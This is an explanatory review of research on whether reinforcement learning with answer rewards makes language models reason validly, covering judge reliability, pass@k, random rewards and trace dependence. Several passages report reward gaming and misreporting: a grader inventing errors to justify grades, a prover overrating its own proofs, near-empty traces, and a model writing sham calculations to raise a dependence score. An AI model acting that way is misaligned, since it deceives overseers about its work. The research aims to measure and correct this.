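In one pass through the training data, the model produced about 230,000 responses. Lu and colleagues counted 20,600 of them as false positives, meaning right answers with flawed reasoning. These made up roughly 16% of the responses with right answers. Judge models identified the false positives, and people who checked 1,000 such cases confirmed an error in 95.8%. The model was only partway through training, so a finished one might do better or worse.

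Lu and colleagues then tested how much information a judge model needs to catch such cases. A 32-billion-parameter judge caught 46% of them when given only the question and the response. Adding the correct answer raised this only slightly, to 50%, while adding a full worked solution raised it to 82%. The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers had found the test cases using judges with access to worked solutions.

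Errors by the judge model make another result hard to interpret. Each ConceptARC puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, one model attempted 160 of these puzzles three times each, and a second model judged whether each reasoning trace showed understanding, separately from whether the answer was correct. The two measures disagreed in 38% of the 480 evaluations.

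This figure also includes wrong answers from models that had understood the puzzle, so it isn't a rate of false positives. A model might output the correct rule, that every shape slides to the right until it hits a wall, then colour one square wrongly and fail. In such cases, a score based on answers underestimates the model. Some of the disagreement may also come from the judge. If a judge misgraded 15% of the traces at random, the measured mismatch would be 15% even for a solver whose answers and reasoning always agreed.

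*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by having people grade the rules. It covers three models, including OpenAI's o3, and applies the same criteria to rules that human participants wrote. The models' stated rules nearly always matched their output grids, even when both were wrong. This is some evidence that the models had used the rules they stated.

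### Whether the gap closes in stronger models

Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe an earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues in which models answered correctly about 16 percentage points more often than they reasoned correctly. The gap grew with model size, as if larger models increasingly produced answers without needing to work them out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the opposite in newer models.

They tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, on proofs in a very simple logical language. A program can check these proofs, so the results don't depend on a judge. In one task, a model reads 300 short proofs, half of them flawed. It has to say whether each proof is correct and, if not, identify the first error.

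| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and right error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 82% | 73% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no more accurate than chance, and it lost more than half of its correct ones when it also had to find the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost none. This is good evidence that the best models reach their verdicts by following the proof, at least in simple logic. But on proofs that rewrite one equation into another, even the best models showed a large gap between judging the proof correctly and also finding the error. The task also uses proofs supplied to the model, so it tests whether a model can detect errors, not whether its own reasoning is valid.

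When the models wrote proofs in the same language, the share accepted depended on how strictly the program checked them. One common slip was to extract the second half of "A and C" with the rule for extracting the first half. A strict checker accepted 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs, while one that overlooked such slips accepted 94%. An audit that fails a solution for any faulty step can therefore reject many solutions whose main argument is sound.

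Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a faulty step in a proof but reject the same step when given it alone. Even the strongest models did this. Being able to identify an invalid inference evidently doesn't stop a model from using it in a longer argument.

Longer arguments are harder in other ways too. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) divides textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 single steps, written in Lean, a programming language for checking that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. For each step, a model receives the facts the textbook has established so far and must prove the next one. The researchers compared a sample of 280 steps with the 280 exercises they came from, allowing eight attempts at each.

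| Model | Single steps proved | Whole exercises proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 39.3% | 7.1% |

Part of the drop comes from errors compounding across steps. The average exercise has between eight and nine steps, and a model with an 87.9% chance of getting each step right would get nine in a row right only 31% of the time. In a whole exercise, the model also has to decide what the steps should be. This seems to be a separate ability, since the top two models did equally well on single steps but not on whole exercises.

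The models may have had valid arguments despite their low scores on whole exercises. Each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens, which is much more restrictive for an entire proof than for one step. Writing in Lean is another obstacle. Xie and colleagues cite a study in which several models produced many correct proofs in ordinary language but almost none in Lean for the same problems.

### Proofs of open problems

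Models can now prove more than exercises and olympiad problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in a single attempt in May 2026. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* discusses these proofs. The proofs of local smoothing and VP ≠ VNP have versions in Lean.

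A Lean check establishes whether the argument is valid without relying on a judge who might miss a gap or be swayed by presentation. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but this is usually far less work than checking the proof. Because the problems were open, the models couldn't have reproduced a known solution. The strongest models of late 2026 can produce long, valid and original arguments, whatever was true of DeepSeek-R1's olympiad answers.

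Checking a proof doesn't show how the model found it. The trace before the proof may have been full of guesses and dead ends, as a mathematician's notes often are, and only the finished argument has to be valid. The check also doesn't show which training produced the ability, since the proof would look the same whether the model had learned from right answers, from graded steps or from the human proofs in its pre-training text. Published proofs are selected from successful attempts, so they can't show how often a model's reasoning is valid.

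If developers use Lean during training, the difference between rewarding answers and rewarding reasoning largely disappears. Lean still returns only "accepted" or "rejected", but it checks the whole proof, so a lucky guess, like adding 4 and 2 in the cookie problem, would earn no reward.

### Training on grades for whole proofs

Most mathematical writing is in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. The model that writes such proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* learns from a second model's grades, so Shao and colleagues first had to train the grader. Starting from 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, they generated candidate proofs and had mathematical experts grade a sample. The grader wrote an analysis of each proof and then its own grade, and earned

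reward = 1 − |its grade − the expert's grade|

provided that it used the right format. This is an answer reward, and it had the usual weakness. The grader could correctly give a bad proof 0 while complaining about errors that weren't there.

The researchers therefore trained a third model to check whether the errors in an analysis were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the grader's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the third model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same. Training on grades alone had produced equally accurate grades with worse reasons, so measuring accuracy could not reveal the difference.

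The model that writes the proofs had a related fault. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to declare a proof correct even if the separate grader could easily find mistakes. Shao and colleagues made it write a self-assessment after each proof and changed its reward to

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The second term is high only if the model predicts its own grade accurately and describes real errors. With a perfect description of the errors, the possible rewards include:

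| Grade of the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that knows its proof is wrong does better to admit it, and better still to fix the error before it finishes.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot, and the grader needed new examples. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with repeated automatic checks. A proof got full marks only if none of the checks found an error that the model could confirm. If each check independently missed 38% of flawed proofs, as GPT-5.2 Pro did on the university problems, eight checks would all miss only about one flawed proof in 2,300. The real benefit is probably smaller, because checks by the same model are likely to miss the same errors. However, Shao and colleagues report that the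 automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs. In both audits of IMO problems, none of DeepSeek-R1's right answers came with a sound solution. But the improvement can't all be attributed to the better grader, because the new model also started from a newer base model, and for the hardest problems it wrote 64 candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

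## How reasoning changes during training on answer rewards

Researchers study how training on answer rewards changes a model's reasoning by comparing the trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning. Most of these comparisons count right answers, and a few also check whether the reasoning traces are valid. They don't test whether the model used its trace to reach the answer.

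### One attempt or many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether training on answer rewards lets a model solve problems that its base model can't solve at all. A base model may solve a problem only once in a hundred tries, so they measured pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in k attempts, with k as high as 1,024.

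In mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts allowed grew. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
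|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was more than four times as likely to solve a training problem on its first attempt, but it could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts. After step 150, its single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the new ones, so much of the later improvement didn't carry over.

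Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because training makes some solutions more common and others rarer. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 3.5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

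Yue and colleagues also compared which of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) each model could solve at least once. The base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. For two of the problems, the researchers calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that they resembled the solutions it was most likely to write. By contrast, a model trained to imitate the reasoning traces of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that answer rewards make a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, while imitation of a stronger model can add new reasoning.

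The evidence that training adds little is stronger than the evidence that it takes anything away. Six models trained from the same base model, each with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, had pass@256 scores within about two points of the base model's on the new problems. On an easier set, all six did slightly better than the base model. The clear losses came with longer training.

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues took the problems each model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts and read every trace that led to a right answer. For the AIME, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the base model occasionally guessed without any working.

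| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The figures are the number of problems with at least one valid trace, excluding one AIME problem where the base model's trace was unclear. The base model evidently could reach most of these answers through valid reasoning, although it rarely did.

### Counting only valid traces

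Wen and colleagues argued that ordinary pass@k overstates the ability of base models, which often reach right answers by bad reasoning. Their stricter version counts a response only if its reasoning trace is also valid. They used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data cutoff, so the model couldn't have memorised their answers.

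The base model's flawed solutions show why the measures disagree. In a 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the model assumed that the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still got the correct answer, 480. In another 2024 problem, about a distance inside a tetrahedron, it filled in a matrix with several wrong numbers, wrote "After calculating the values" without doing the calculation, and gave the correct answer, 104. It may have remembered that answer, because the 2024 problems were public before the model's release.

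The trained model had less of an advantage on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could already produce valid solutions within a few attempts, so there was little room to improve. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues think this is because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

They also repeated the training themselves to see when the reasoning changed. Before starting, they had the base model attempt every training question 64 times, and called a question easy if at least one attempt was right. Valid reasoning became more common from the start, and within 20 steps the model's strict score on the 2024 AIME had clearly improved. After 180 steps, the model was answering most easy questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those right answers still had flawed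 traces. On the hard questions too, the share of answers that were right grew faster than the share of those right answers that had valid traces.

GRPO itself probably explains part of this, because a question stops affecting training once all the responses to it reach the right answer, no matter how many of the traces are flawed. The pressure towards valid reasoning that Wen and colleagues' theorem predicts therefore stops when the answers become reliable, which can happen while the reasoning is still unreliable.

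### How both hand checks can be right

Wen and colleagues also read many of the base model's solutions by hand and found that it often reached right answers by flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues had found at least one solution with valid reasoning for nearly every problem they checked. These findings are compatible, because a model whose reasoning is often flawed, even when its answer is right, can still produce a valid solution in one of its many attempts at a problem.

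Suppose a base model attempts a problem 1,024 times and gets 20 right answers, only one of them with a valid trace. Yue and colleagues would count this as a problem the model can solve by valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues would find that 95% of its right answers came with flawed traces. For k = 64, ordinary pass@k would be 73%, and the stricter version, which also requires a valid trace, would be 6%.

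But at k = 1,024 both measures would be 100%, so this can't explain why Wen and colleagues still found a gap there. The models were different, which may account for some of it. Yue and colleagues' hand check on the AIME used a model with seven billion parameters and covered only a handful of problems.

The two groups may also have had different standards for a valid trace. Yue and colleagues print a solution by their base model as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items listed. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it arrives at the correct answer of 73. The method is sound, but a strict judge would reject the trace for its arithmetic. Wen and colleagues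 instructed their judge to look for calculation errors.

Wen and colleagues had a language model with only eight billion parameters check each trace three times. They plotted the results under three rules, which accepted a trace if any, most or all of the checks were favourable. Even the strictest rule may let many flawed traces through, since much larger models have passed more than a third of flawed university-level proofs, and checks by the same model tend to miss the same errors.

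The judge's mistakes could favour either model. A base model's score at large k may depend on one or two valid traces per problem, so wrongly rejecting a single trace can make it fail the problem, while a trained model with hundreds of valid traces would be unaffected. Wrongly accepting flawed traces would help the base model more, since it has more of them. The judge may also be more likely to accept reasoning like its own, which it learned from DeepSeek-R1's long traces, and repeating the check wouldn't remove that bias. The gap on the AIME is good evidence that training made valid reasoning more common, but its size at k = 1,024 is much less certain.

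### Rewards that ignore correctness

If answer rewards mainly bring out reasoning that a model already has, rewards that carry little or no information about the right answer might do the same. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several such rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

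| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance, with even odds | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding a model's responses at random produced almost three quarters of the improvement that came from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach a model which reasoning works, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had.

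Shao and colleagues found that the model often wrote its working as a Python program, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses that contained code and 28.0% on the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. If accuracy on each kind of response had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised overall accuracy by only about eight points, and even 100% would have added less than 12, so something else must also have improved.

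Random rewards usually failed on other model families. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the two OLMo models gained significantly only when rewarded for right answers. Even with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding right answers worked clearly better on the 2025 AIME, where the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, the rule that limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore reinforce whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's output more predictable, but found that greater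 predictability isn't enough to improve its accuracy. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark without this contamination, only rewards for correct answers produced stable gains.

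The starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the Qwen base models did much worse when the researchers used the official chat format, so some of the gain from training could come from adapting to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat its base model with a good prompt, which requires no extra training.

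Memorised test problems can't be the whole explanation. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. Random rewards did little for a copy from the end of general pre-training, but sometimes produced large gains in a slightly later copy, saved after the developers had switched to a more selective mixture of data. This difference remained when both copies trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. When those responses came from the later copy, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7.

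In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from this training, because both the questions and the rewards were random.

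However, the 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and finding the best run requires checking its answers. The averages, which better show what random rewards do on their own, were much lower. In one set of 16 runs, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the average gain was 4.5 points.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, ran a control experiment with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base. In each problem, the model must apply several filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers, then compute a result such as the count or the median. A program generates the problems, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Three training runs used the same 100 problems and settings and differed only in the reward.

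| Reward | Accuracy on 300 new problems |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% |
| Right answer | 78.7% |
| Any clearly stated answer | 63.7% |
| Chance, with even odds | 47.7% |

Only the reward for right answers improved the model's score. Random rewards lowered it by almost 20 points, far more than chance variation among 300 problems would explain. The format reward lowered it by 3.6 points, which could be noise. Chaudhry ran each of these two controls only once, and another run might have gone differently.

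The result also depended on how Chaudhry generated the answers. In the table, the model always chose its most likely next token. When it sampled at random instead, as it does during training, the format reward raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, apparently because the share of responses that stated a clear answer rose from 77% to 99%. A researcher who measured only sampled accuracy might have mistaken this for better reasoning. Models trained on right answers reached 70.1% to 77.1% when sampled the same way. But given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 98% of the problems and the trained ones about 96%, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

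Random rewards sometimes raise scores almost as much as rewards for right answers, but the two can change a model's reasoning differently. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewarding right answers made a Qwen model write less code in its traces and reason more in ordinary language, while random and format rewards had no significant effect on how much code it wrote. Similar scores after training are therefore weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

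### Whether training creates new strategies

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary language model's strategy is new, because nobody knows everything in its pre-training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language of 20 letters. The language's rules allow a single letter to replace certain strings. For example, "nd" can become "q", "iq" can become "s", and "qs" can become "a".

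In pre-training, the model saw long chains of random steps, each applying one rule forwards or backwards. It then had to reduce a string to a single letter by writing out the steps. It earned a reward of 1 if each line began with the result of the line before and the last letter was right. The reward didn't depend on whether the steps followed the rules, so the model could have earned it with invalid steps.

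The model could write no more than 256 tokens. At the lowest of five difficulty levels, a solution that applied one rule at a time would fit. Each higher level needed one more step than the last, so the model could solve those problems only by finding a shorter way. For the string "ndiq", the options include:

| Approach | Steps |
|---|---|
| One rule at a time | ndiq → qiq → qs → a |
| Two successive rules in one step | ndiq → qiq → a |
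| Two separate replacements in one step | ndiq → qs → a |

Both shorter solutions are valid, but pre-training never included steps like these. Because the researchers knew all the rules, a program could check every step the model wrote.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two highest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After training with GRPO, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at applying single rules. Steps that combined rules began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single-rule steps by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the combinations it used had appeared earlier in training.

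Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training the model only to imitate its own successful solutions, much as STaR does. This worked faster at first but soon stopped improving, and the model kept writing many invalid steps. The difference lies in how the two methods treat failures. For a group of G responses with n successes, GRPO makes a feature more common if

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, where k⁺ is the number of successes that contain the feature and k⁻ the number of failures that do. Suppose an invalid step appears in one of two successes and in both of two failures. The result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less common. Imitation ignores the failures and copies the step from the successful response.

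Comparing successes with failures removes invalid steps that usually fail, but not those that reliably give the right answer. For the shortcut in the cookie problem, the comparison gives 1/3 − 0/5 = +0.33, so GRPO makes the shortcut more common.

Pre-training determined whether the new strategies appeared. They emerged earlier and more strongly when the pre-training chains often contained several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept the same number of reductions but scattered them among other steps, the model rarely learned to combine them. It seems to have needed practice carrying out a reduction over several steps, as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

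The researchers then repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, using invented names for the gates so that it couldn't rely on what it already knew. They then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers within a limit of 128 tokens. Each of the four harder levels had 40 circuits, and every circuit needed steps that removed several gates at once. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at these levels within 16 attempts, while the model before reinforcement learning rarely solved any within 1,024. A program checked every step in the trained model's solutions, and none of its right answers relied on an invalid step.

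The variable names changed with every circuit, so the model couldn't have succeeded by memorising strings. In the table below, "xor" means that exactly one of two statements is true.

| Combined step | Needed during training | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X xor (Y xor Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y xor not-Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y xor Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

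The third step works for the same reason as the first, since "Y xor Y" is always false and adding something false to either expression changes nothing. The model applied this idea to a case that training never required. It didn't discover the fourth step, which uses a different idea.

These experiments are strong evidence against the view that answer rewards can only make complete solutions more frequent. But the strategies were new only in a limited sense, because the model had already learned every rule it needed. It could not solve the harder problems because applying those rules one at a time made the solutions too long. Training taught it to combine the rules into valid steps that shortened solutions. This is a real improvement in reasoning, but a smaller one than discovering a principle that its earlier training lacked. Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with these, because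 their models had no comparable pressure to find shorter solutions and the base models could already solve most of the test problems.

### Repairing reasoning after bad examples

Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before they begin reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted such solutions to see whether answer rewards could undo the damage. They used OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and solutions to the GSM8K word problems.

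They first collected wrong solutions from an early training run and sorted the mistakes into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and recalculated everything that followed. In one problem, six students are half of those with brown eyes, and the students with brown eyes are two thirds of the class. The correct working for the class size is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18. Replacing the division with multiplication changes the second step to 12 × 3 × 2 = 72, which becomes the final answer.

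The researchers varied the type of mistake, its position, the share of solutions affected, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 sets of examples, including the version with no mistakes. They trained a model on each set, then trained it further using GRPO with rewards for correct answers. In the scores below, a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

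| Training before GRPO | Score before GRPO | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
| Solutions that all contain mistakes (average) | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight nonsense sums | not stated | 69.3% |
| None | not stated | 35.0% |

A model trained on one set of examples got almost no answers right before GRPO. After GRPO, no model trained on spoiled solutions scored more than 1.8 points below the one trained on correct solutions. Across all 361 sets, models' scores before and after GRPO were practically uncorrelated.

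The eight sums were short examples in the required format, such as "655 + 115 = 26". They contained no useful reasoning, yet they prepared the model better than thousands of correct solutions did. Misra and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learns the form of a solution from the examples and then develops the reasoning through reinforcement learning. They think long training on detailed solutions may also have made the model less likely to try other approaches.

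Much of the model's arithmetic ability probably came from pre-training. A few thousand bad examples may have changed what the model usually wrote without removing that ability, in which case GRPO only had to restore it. Formatting also partly explains the low score without any examples, because the marking program accepted an answer only after a particular symbol and the model's solutions were badly laid out. With 32 attempts instead of two, this model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the best alternatives were less than ten points ahead.

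Misra and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they can't tell how much of the recovered reasoning was valid. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain a score of 60% on problems with numerical answers. But some of the models had learned from examples that reached the right answer by a wrong calculation, and an answer reward wouldn't penalise them for reaching right answers the same way.

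## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model can write a valid reasoning trace but get its answer some other way, like Lehrer's lawyer, who had a sound proof of his client's innocence but believed him innocent because of tarot cards. Reading the trace won't reveal this, so researchers cut the trace short, replace it or train a model to do without it, and see what happens to the answer. These experiments test whether the answer causally depends on the trace. A model can pass them even if its trace is entirely wrong, so they don't show whether the reasoning is valid.

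### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what answer rewards do to a model's reliance on its trace. They stop the model partway through the trace, make it answer at once, and record how likely it is to give the answer it gave after the full trace. They do this at every possible stopping point and average the differences:

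dependence = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For two probabilities p and q of giving an answer, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

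It is 0 if p and q are equal and, with base-2 logarithms, never more than 1.

Suppose one model works out the cookie problem as it writes, and another has memorised the answer. Each calculation counts as a single token here, to keep the sum short.

| Trace so far | Chance of answering 6 (calculates) | JS | Chance of answering 6 (remembers) | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0 |
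| 8 × 12 = 96 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first model's dependence is 0.23 and the second's is 0. However, a model can score low even if it used its trace. It might reach its answer in the first tenth of the trace and spend the rest checking it. Its dependence could then be no more than about 0.1, even if the reasoning in that first tenth produced the answer.

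Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, is about whether an outsider could get the answer from the trace. They delete the final answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which has to follow the reasoning to an answer. It does this once with the question and once without:

sufficiency = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they don't

A trace reading "count the cookies and share them out equally" would score 0, because GPT-4o-mini could reach 6 only with the question. A trace with the full working would score 1. The measure is lenient, because a trace can leave out steps or contain false ones and still lead GPT-4o-mini to the same answer with and without the question.

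### What answer rewards did to forty tasks

Yu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions but not yet given this kind of reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark, with 20,000 examples per task.

Dependence fell in 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell in 17. By the end, dependence was below 0.1 in 18 tasks, so stopping the model early hardly changed its answer. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and sufficiency fell in most of the others. If the trace was informative before training on a task, it tended to be informative afterwards too, which suggests that the reward mostly reinforced the model's existing behaviour.

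Some traces ended up almost empty. Given a futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" signs between some squares, the trained model wrote only that the player needed to find the correct number for each square. After training on the same task, a Llama model of similar size gave the trace "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its instructions.

To test whether such traces contributed anything, the researchers trained the same model again with instructions to answer directly. In tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct-answer models did slightly better, by 5.3 points on average. In tasks where at least one measure ended higher, models that wrote reasoning did better by 18 points. This comparison is stronger evidence than the dependence score because it isn't affected by when in the trace a model settles on its answer.

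The results were more favourable for hard mathematics. On the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, dependence from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn to solve such problems without better intermediate steps.

But their example of a trace after this training is a false positive. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with area 4.5. The model treated the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and also got 4.5 by using a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. Another model could easily follow this working to the same answer without seeing the question. A trace can therefore be both used and sufficient even when it describes the wrong shape.

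The results also varied with model size. With 1.5 billion parameters, scores on both measures were low for most tasks at the end of training. Sufficiency generally rose during training with seven billion parameters, but dependence was still close to zero on some tasks.

### Getting a model to use its trace

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the results. For the first, they chose eight tasks in which both measures had ended near zero, such as rotating a grid of numbers, counting the ones in a binary number and solving small sudokus. A stronger model, o3-mini, wrote step-by-step solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, with the final answers left out, and then trained it on answer rewards as before.

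| Expert traces imitated first | Dependence at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even a handful of expert traces improved accuracy. It stalled at about 30% without any traces and reached between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Every run used the same answer reward, so what the reward reinforced depended on how the model was reasoning when training with it began.

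Their other method needs no expert traces. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = score for the answer + w × dependence (or w × sufficiency)

A weight of w = 1 worked best. To save computation, the researchers cut each trace at ten points instead of at every token. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer rewards alone. A model could have inflated its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when the researchers removed any restatement of the question before scoring.

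Neither of these extra rewards depends on whether the steps are correct. After training with the dependence reward, one model had to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote a binary number with eight ones and then answered 16. The correct count is 17. The model had learned to write what looked like a calculation, but its answer didn't follow from it. It could also have raised its dependence score by leaving the decisive step until the end.

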